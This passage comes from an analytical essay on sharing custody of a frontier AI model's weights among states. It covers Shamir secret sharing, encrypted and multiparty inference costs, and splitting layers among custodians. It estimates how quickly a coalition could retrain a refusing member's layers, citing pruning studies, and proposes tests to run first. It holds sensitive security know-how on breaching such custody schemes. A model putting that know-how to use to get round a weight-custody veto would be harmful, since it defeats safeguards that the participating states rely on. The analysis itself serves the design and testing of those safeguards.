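If each custodian is reachable 99% of the time, a 3-of-5 group would be unable to decrypt the weights for only about five minutes a year, while a five-way layer split would be unavailable for about 18 days. A 5-of-5 rule gives every custodian a veto that the others can't overcome by retraining part of the model. But Karnin and colleagues note that in schemes that need every piece, destroying one makes the secret unrecoverable. The custodians would then have to train the model again from the beginning. If a layer split lost a piece, they could train replacement layers, perhaps with little compute. That option weakens each custodian's veto, but it also protects against losing the model.

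Members can also hold different numbers of pieces. In Shamir's example, three pieces are enough to sign a company's cheques, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. Unequal shares could help fix a gap between the voting and decryption rules in Forethought's proposal. The proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, and major decisions, including the release of the weights, need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members, so none can pass without the United States. But the decryption rule counts only founding members, so six of the other eight could decrypt the model without the United States. The project could close the gap by encrypting the weights twice, then sharing one key equally among the founding members and the other in proportion to votes.

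The custodians can replace their shares without changing the secret. In the example, someone draws the line 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, and gives the custodians its values 2, 4 and 6. Each custodian adds the value it receives to its old share. Modulo 11, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0, which lie on the line 7 + 5x. The secret is still 7, but old shares no longer work with new ones. Combining custodian 1's old share, 10, with custodian 2's new share, 6, gives 3 instead of 7. If the custodians replace the shares every year, a thief needs three from the same year. With a 2% annual chance of a leak at each custodian, this lowers the risk of the secret being stolen within ten years from about 5% to about 0.08%.

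Replacing shares doesn't stop custodians from using old ones they kept. If the custodians raise the threshold from three to four, any three who saved their earlier shares and fragments can still decrypt the earlier file.

A custodian can also cheat when the group combines its shares. If custodian 2 reports 3 instead of 2, custodian 1 calculates a secret of 6, while custodian 2 can use custodian 1's honest share to calculate the true secret, 7. Krawczyk proposed attaching signatures or fingerprints that expose altered shares. This works as long as most custodians are honest, so a 3-of-5 group can tolerate two cheaters. The custodians still have to trust the dealer, who has seen the whole model and might hand out inconsistent shares.

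### The weights have to be somewhere when the model runs

Shamir's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the signature key from three cards, signs, and destroys the key. A data centre could decrypt a model the same way, but signing takes a moment, while a model that serves users stays in memory for months, where the host can read all the weights. If the host copies them, it no longer needs the other custodians' consent. A threshold therefore controls the first use of a model, whereas a layer split requires every custodian to help generate every token.

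If the United States took over the data centres while the model was running, they would already contain the weights in readable form, and only the kill switches in Forethought's proposal might still help.

Secure enclaves could reduce the risk from the host. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute put a model and confidential test questions into one enclave, so that neither party could read the other's material. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests similar hardware for multilateral agreements, though not as a complete solution.

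### Computing on shares

Alternatively, custodians can use multiparty computation to calculate with their shares and reveal only the result, without ever assembling the weights. Addition is easy because each custodian only has to add its own shares. Suppose a second secret, 2, is shared using the line 2 + 4x modulo 11, which gives shares 6, 10 and 3. When the custodians add these to their shares of the first secret, 7, they get 5, 1 and 8, which are shares of the sum, 9.

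Multiplication is harder. Multiplying the shares gives 5, 9 and 4, which encode the right product (14, or 3 mod 11) but lie on a parabola instead of a line, so recovering the product takes three custodians instead of two. Another multiplication would raise that number again, so the custodians have to exchange messages after each round of multiplications to convert their shares back to points on a line.

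Under a 3-of-5 rule, the secrets lie on parabolas, and the product of two parabolas is a curve that takes five points to determine. With the standard method, all five custodians must therefore take part in the multiplications, so any one of them can stop the joint calculation. But any three can still decrypt the weights and run the model by themselves.

Another approach is homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The custodians could each hold a share of the key and jointly decrypt each answer, which would give them control over every use of the network.

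The obstacle is speed. In 2018, Martic and colleagues cited overheads for single multiplications of more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times with multiparty computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured whole small neural networks and found that multiparty computation took 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary computation, even without network traffic.

For language models the overhead is much larger. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and estimates that a model with 70 billion weights would run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal. Most of the overhead comes from steps other than multiplying by weights, such as turning attention scores into proportions. These steps involve comparisons and exponentials, which take many rounds of messages.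 The table gives the time per token, and the last two columns are projections.

| System and method | 7 to 13 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
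| NEXUS, homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

SIGMA's times do not include preparation. For a model with 70 billion weights, its dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of new random material for each token, which would take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to joint custody. It divided the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama among three parties so that any two could reconstruct them, and took about five minutes to generate one token, including the time to process the prompt. Scaling up the figures of Das and colleagues gives about 47 minutes per token for a 120-billion-weight model, or 16 days for a 500-token answer. In a layer split, sending the messages for the same answer between capitals takes 50 seconds. PUMA's times were measured on a fast local network, and its many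 rounds of messages would take longer between countries.

Many of the other systems are designed to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, and the company can keep its own weights in readable form. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. A joint project, by contrast, would have to hide the weights from everyone who does the computing, which generally takes more resources.

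There has been progress, but it is uneven. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for homomorphic encryption to less than 100 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on a graphics processor. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 systems, reports that models of about this size are the largest run under homomorphic encryption. Most systems also go back to the user after every token. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole process encrypted on the server, and a single token from the smallest GPT-2 took 544 seconds on a modern chip. In multiparty computation, Ma and colleagues improved on SIGMA by 1.24 to 1.5 times. Removing an overhead of 1,000 times would take 17 successive gains of 1.5 times. By Das and colleagues' count, the largest model size run with full protection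 has remained at 13 billion weights since 2024.

States that distrust each other would also need stronger guarantees than most of these systems give. Of the 62, 55 assume that participants follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages they see. PUMA also assumes that no two of its three parties work together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most multiparty methods for neural networks support at most four participants. Theirs supports more, but they tested it on image classifiers and also assumed that participants follow the protocol. None of these methods hides the model's answers from the people who receive them, so a coalition could still collect them and train a copy.

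For now, a joint project could run its model from layer shards and use secret sharing for files that nobody needs to run, such as old versions and backups. To preserve C's veto, the members could give an outside body a key share that is needed to decrypt any backup of C's layers. That body would release the share only if C agreed or had really lost its layers.

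## Assessing a five-state scheme with numbers

Suppose five states split the imaginary 100-layer model, with custodians A to E each holding 20 consecutive layers. The project trained the model in 90 days on one cluster, a large group of linked processors. An assessor can judge the scheme in six steps:

1. Name the coalition.
2. List what it has: shards, data, records and computing power.
3. Fix the performance that would count as escape, meaning that the coalition no longer needs the missing custodian.
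4. Estimate the completion cost as a share of the original training.
5. Convert that share into days and money.
6. Compare the days with the time the other states need to notice and respond.

A cost estimate means little unless it comes with the coalition, access and target it assumes, so those come first.

### The coalition, its access and its target

In the base case, C refuses and the other four want to carry on. They have 80 layers, the architecture and the training data. D has kept the outputs of C's layers from past queries, and A and B can recompute the matching inputs. The base case also assumes that the training site deleted its complete copy and that no public model has layers that could replace C's. If a complete copy survives, the completion cost is zero and the assessor can stop there.

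Defining escape by loss alone would leave out the effect of reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers' safety standards, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A coalition might restore the loss and still have to repeat much of the reinforcement learning, or fall slightly short on loss and make up for it with extra reinforcement learning. The assessor should therefore set a minimum score for each ability the members care about, and include reinforcement learning in the cost.

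The threshold shouldn't be lower than the score of the best model the coalition can download for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. If the joint model were as good as Fable 5.2, a repaired version scoring below 337 would give the coalition little reason to break a treaty. Many of the healed models in pruning studies lost more performance than the gap between these two scores, so their quick recoveries don't necessarily count as escape.

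### What the nearest experiments support

No one seems to have published a test that replaces a fixed fifth of a current frontier model's layers with new ones and trains the model back to full performance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that little work existed on splitting models for shared governance and called for tests of how well it works. Four more recent projects come fairly close to the layer-replacement test.

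The example nearest in size comes from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes Polaris, a telephone assistant for patients. Its developers cut Llama 3.1 from 405 billion weights to 300 billion by removing upper layers, then trained the smaller model further to repair the damage. They report that performance stayed level, but they give only speeds for the smaller model, not its training budget or ability scores, so an assessor can't work out a completion cost.

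In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) reduced the same Llama model to 253 billion weights and repaired it by training on about 65 billion tokens, using the original as a teacher. That is roughly 0.4% of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama's original training, and the result matched or beat the original on several tests. However, they removed attention from many layers, narrowed some, and merged 49 of the attention-free layers to run in parallel. Much of each layer's function survived, which wouldn't be true of C's layers.

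*The Structural Scalpel* (2025) is a closer match to losing a shard because it removed consecutive layers. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3 kept 95% of its average test score after losing 20% of its layers, and 91% after losing 30%. However, the method selected which layers to remove, whereas a coalition has to do without whichever ones the treaty gave to C.

The most useful evidence on retraining comes from *SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It removed four of the 24 layers (17%) from a 15-billion-weight model and trained the rest on 120 billion tokens, with the intact model as teacher.

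| Version | Factual questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6 | 82.4 |
| Middle layers removed | 42.0 | 11.2 |
| Middle layers removed, then trained | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Last layers removed | 73.9 | 2.1 |
| Last layers removed, then trained | 73.0 | 77.9 |

The model recovered 90% to 94% of its mathematics score, far more than in the smaller healing experiments. 120 billion tokens would be 0.8% of a 15-trillion-token training run.

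A coalition wouldn't have the intact model as a teacher, but a second experiment suggests this may matter less than it seems. Tang and colleagues shrank an 80-billion-weight model to 23 billion weights by removing the last quarter of its layers, narrowing the rest and merging experts. After training on 120 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 83.2 on GSM8K with the original as its teacher and 81.8 without a teacher, compared with 90.1 for the original.

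A model of the same shape, trained from random weights with the teacher's help, reached 73.4. Much of the mathematics score therefore came from good data and a good teacher, and the surviving weights added about ten points. GSM8K is also easy by current standards. A frontier model's ability to do long research tasks may recover much more slowly, but nobody has measured that.

### Days and dollars

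With this evidence, the completion costs in the next table can only be scenarios. The 2% case stands for a cheap repair like those in the pruning studies. The 40% case is the figure that Martic and colleagues reported for small networks in 2018, and 60% is close to the lowest cost of repairing mismatched shards in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. If h is the completion cost as a share of the original training and s is the coalition's computing power as a share of the original cluster's, then

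days = 90 × h / s.

The last column applies h to the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading run in 2028.

| Completion cost | Same cluster | A tenth of its power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 days | 18 days | $130 million |
| 10% | 9 days | 90 days | $660 million |
| 40% | 36 days | 360 days | $2.6 billion |
| 60% | 54 days | 540 days | $4.0 billion |

Ninety days is a realistic length for the original run. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong puts outside estimates for the largest runs at three to four months.

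The table covers one successful attempt. A coalition would also need time to prepare, and three attempts at 10% would cost as much as one at 30%. But the coalition can do much of its experimenting on small models, and a state that already owns the processors mainly has to pay for electricity and postpone other work.

### How quickly the others would have to react

The other states have to notice the training, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose this takes them 21, 14 and 10 days, or 45 in total. They are in time only if completion takes longer than that, which means that

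h > s × 45 / 90.

Completing the model has to take more than 50% of the original training compute if the coalition has the original cluster, but 5% is enough if it has a tenth of that computing power. The 45-day figure is made up. The members would have to find their own by rehearsing, preferably with one member hiding a real training job from the others.

The other four states could train a replacement for C's layers while C is still cooperating and keep it in reserve. If C later refused, the refusal would delay them only by the time it takes to load a file. The retraining delay is therefore useful only if the members can detect a large training run while it is going on, even when no one has refused anything. Completions that need less compute are harder to detect as well as faster, because 18 days on a tenth of a cluster looks much like ordinary work.

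### A missing first shard, a missing middle shard and two missing shards

The estimate is lower when C's middle layers are missing, because pruned models perform better without middle layers than without early ones, middle blocks lost during training took little compute to refill, and D has records of exactly what C's layers should produce. An assessor should plan for 2% to 10%. There is fairly firm evidence that this would be enough to recover a useful model, but little evidence on whether that model would equal the original on the hardest tasks.

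If A refuses instead, the estimate goes up, because the early layers were the hardest to replace in the large models that Huang and colleagues tested. This is probably because later layers rely on them. Bercovich and colleagues removed one layer at a time from their reduced Llama model and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. All the later layers depended strongly on layers 0 and 5, both of which would be in A's shard.

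But Shrestha and colleagues found early layers in a Qwen model that they could remove with almost no effect, so the pattern isn't universal. B also receives everything A's layers produce, and A's input is just text. There is moderately strong evidence that losing A does more immediate damage, but only weak evidence that A's layers cost more to replace after long training. A range of 10% to 40% seems reasonable, though a cautious project wouldn't rely on anything above 10%.

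The cost can't be lower with two shards missing than with one, since a coalition that has C's layers could discard them, but this doesn't show how much higher it is. Yun and colleagues removed 15 of the 40 layers from Qwen3-14B, close to two shards' worth, and their best repair without retraining reached an average accuracy of only 43.6%. If the tests were the same as in their main experiments, guessing would have scored about 36%. Minitron, which lost half its layers, scored at most half as high as the original in mathematics, even after 94 billion tokens of training and some further healing. The results from Tang and colleagues are more encouraging for a coalition, but they removed only a quarter of the layers, and most of the weights they cut came from the model's width and its experts. The cost could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

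The difficulty of recovering the weights also depends on which two shards are missing. If B and D refuse, C has records of what B's layers produced and can recompute what went into D's, and E has records of what D's layers produced. The coalition can then train two blocks of 20 layers, each with known inputs and outputs. If B and C refuse, it has to train one block of 40 layers with no record of what B's layers passed to C's. Two states that expect to be outvoted together should therefore ask for neighbouring shards.

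### The veto is weakest against the strongest state

The same shard protects much better against some opponents than others. By Abecassis and colleagues' estimates, the United States has 15 times as much computing capacity as the EU. If each devoted the same share of its capacity to replacing the shard, a job that took the United States 9 days would take the EU 135.

Suppose one member, L, has as much computing power as the original cluster and the other four each have a fortieth of that. Completing any one shard takes 10% of the original training compute.

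| Who refuses | Coalition's power, relative to the cluster | Time to replace the shard |
|---|---|---|
| One of the smaller states | 1.075 | 8 days |
| L | 0.1 | 90 days |

L's veto lasts almost eleven times as long as anyone else's, although all five states hold the same number of layers. If L and one smaller state both refuse, the remaining three must replace two shards with 0.075 of the cluster's power, which would take 480 days at 40%. No breach is likely to succeed quickly without L, so in practice the scheme protects L from the others much better than it protects them from L.

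The members could partly compensate by giving L the shard that is easiest to replace. If replacing L's shard took 5% of the original training compute, the other four would need 45 days to do it. For a smaller state's veto to last 45 days, replacing its shard would have to take about 54%, and no evidence suggests that shards of one model can differ that much. Controlling the processors would help more. Forethought's proposal to let every founding member switch off the project's data centres would reduce L's advantage, but only if L has few large data centres of its own.

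### What the coalition could do instead

A coalition can ignore its shards and train its own model, which takes 90 days on the original cluster and 900 with a tenth of the computing power. It can also wait for somebody to publish an equally good one. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score a leading closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Raschka found that several important open-weight releases were about two to six months behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the usual lag at 4.4 months and cites an estimate of four months from the research organisation Epoch AI.

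For a coalition with a tenth of the cluster, waiting 93 days takes about as long as a completion that uses 10% of the training compute. If completion needs more compute than that, waiting is faster and uses none. The 360 and 540 days in the table therefore overstate how long a veto can delay a weak coalition, at least when the joint model is no better than the best public one.

A joint model might well be better than that. Developers have stronger models than they release, and the members may have trained theirs on secret data that no open model has seen. The supply of open models could also end. Mozilla reports that the United States recently debated banning them and decided against it.

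Training an equally capable model from scratch also takes less computing power every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or nearly half each year.

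At that rate, training from scratch would cost less than 60% of the original run after ten months and less than 40% after about a year and a half. After five years, training a model equal to the $6.6 billion one would cost about $280 million, even if processors got no cheaper. The cost of completing the model can't stay above these figures, whatever the shards contain.

Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models. If the gains from better models and methods carried over but those from better data did not, the cost of starting again would take about four years to fall to 40%.

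More recent data suggest that a frontier model may lose its lead faster than that. OpenAI published the loss that 13 models achieved on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If a joint model's loss were 0.05 lower than a developer's, the developer would need 27 months to catch up at the old rate and less than four at the new one.

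Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean cheaper training, because some of it may come from larger clusters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in computing efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. gw attributes the acceleration to two years of delayed research and a long-postponed increase in scale arriving together, in which case the fast rate may not last. Until this is clearer, a treaty should require members to recalculate the completion cost and the cost of starting again at set intervals, perhaps every six months.

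### Tests to run before relying on shards

The project can measure completion costs on siblings, which are smaller models with the same architecture, data and training method as the joint model. Models from other families are a poor substitute. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, some removals sharply reduced performance in mathematics or programming, but the depths of those layers differed between families.

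For each sibling, a team should remove each of the five shards in turn, put new layers in the gap and retrain, repeating this at each of the four levels of access, from no queries to activations on both sides of the gap. That makes about 20 trials per sibling, plus some with two shards missing. The team should include outsiders whose only job is to reduce the resources needed for recovery. They should be free to change the learning rate schedule, fill the gap with layers from a public model and use any method published since the last round.

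Measuring the damage before retraining isn't enough. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes a layer's importance (how much performance drops when it is removed) from its recoverability (how well the model performs after retraining). The two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. In the 24-layer model that Tang and colleagues tested, removing the last four layers hurt mathematics performance more than removing four middle ones, but it recovered further after retraining.

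The trials should report several abilities separately, because an average would hide differences between them. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 layers from a small Llama model, it kept 43% of its score for following instructions, 6% for producing text in a required structure and none for function calling. For a joint model, the trials should include long programming and research tasks and test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

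Interpreting the results requires two controls. One is a sibling trained from random weights with the same budget and schedule as the retraining, to measure how much the surviving layers contribute. The other is an intact sibling given the same extra training, to check whether the training data alone improve test scores.

The cost is substantial but affordable. If the project trains two siblings, one with 1% of the main run's compute and one with 0.1%, training them takes 1.1% of the main run. If each trial uses up to 10% of its sibling's original training compute, 20 trials on each sibling take up to another 2.2%. For a $6.6 billion model, the total is up to about $220 million, before repeats and controls.

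Tests on small sibling models may make shards look safer than they are. Bercovich and colleagues found that merging layers worked better in larger models, which suggests that larger models depend less on each layer's exact computation. If completion takes relatively less compute for the larger sibling than for the small one, the project should expect it to take relatively less still for the full model.

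Martic and colleagues also suggested searching automatically for architectures that are hard to complete. But such a search finds networks that resist the retraining methods used in the search, and a coalition may use a different method.

### Findings that should fail a scheme

Any one of these is enough to reject layer shards as a veto:

- In any trial, a plausible coalition reaches the escape threshold faster than the other members can react.
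- Recorded activations make completion cheap, and nobody can verify that the custodians aren't keeping them.
- A member may have a complete copy, a recent earlier version or a public model close enough to supply the missing layers.
- The most powerful member can afford to train an equal model from scratch, or anyone can download one.
- Performance is still rising when the trials run out of budget at a cost the coalition could afford to exceed.
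- The result holds for one ability or one family of models and not for the others tested.

A scheme that passes has withstood only the methods the testers tried, so the members should keep testing it for as long as they rely on it.

### When a few weeks are worth having

A scheme that fails as a veto can still be useful as a delay. If the members can switch off the project's data centres within days, even 9 days may be enough, provided they notice the training when it starts. A delay also helps when the danger is a minister, a general or a group of engineers acting without their government's approval, because they may not be able to use a large cluster for a week without being questioned.

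The time spent on a replacement can also matter when the joint model's lead is short. If open models catch up in 93 days, a coalition that spends 36 days on a replacement loses more than a third of its lead. The same 36 days would matter little for a model that stays ahead for three years.

In all these cases, the treaty should state which coalition the shards are meant to delay, for how many days, and what the other members will do in that time. If the other members have no agreed response, the coalition can wait until its training finishes.
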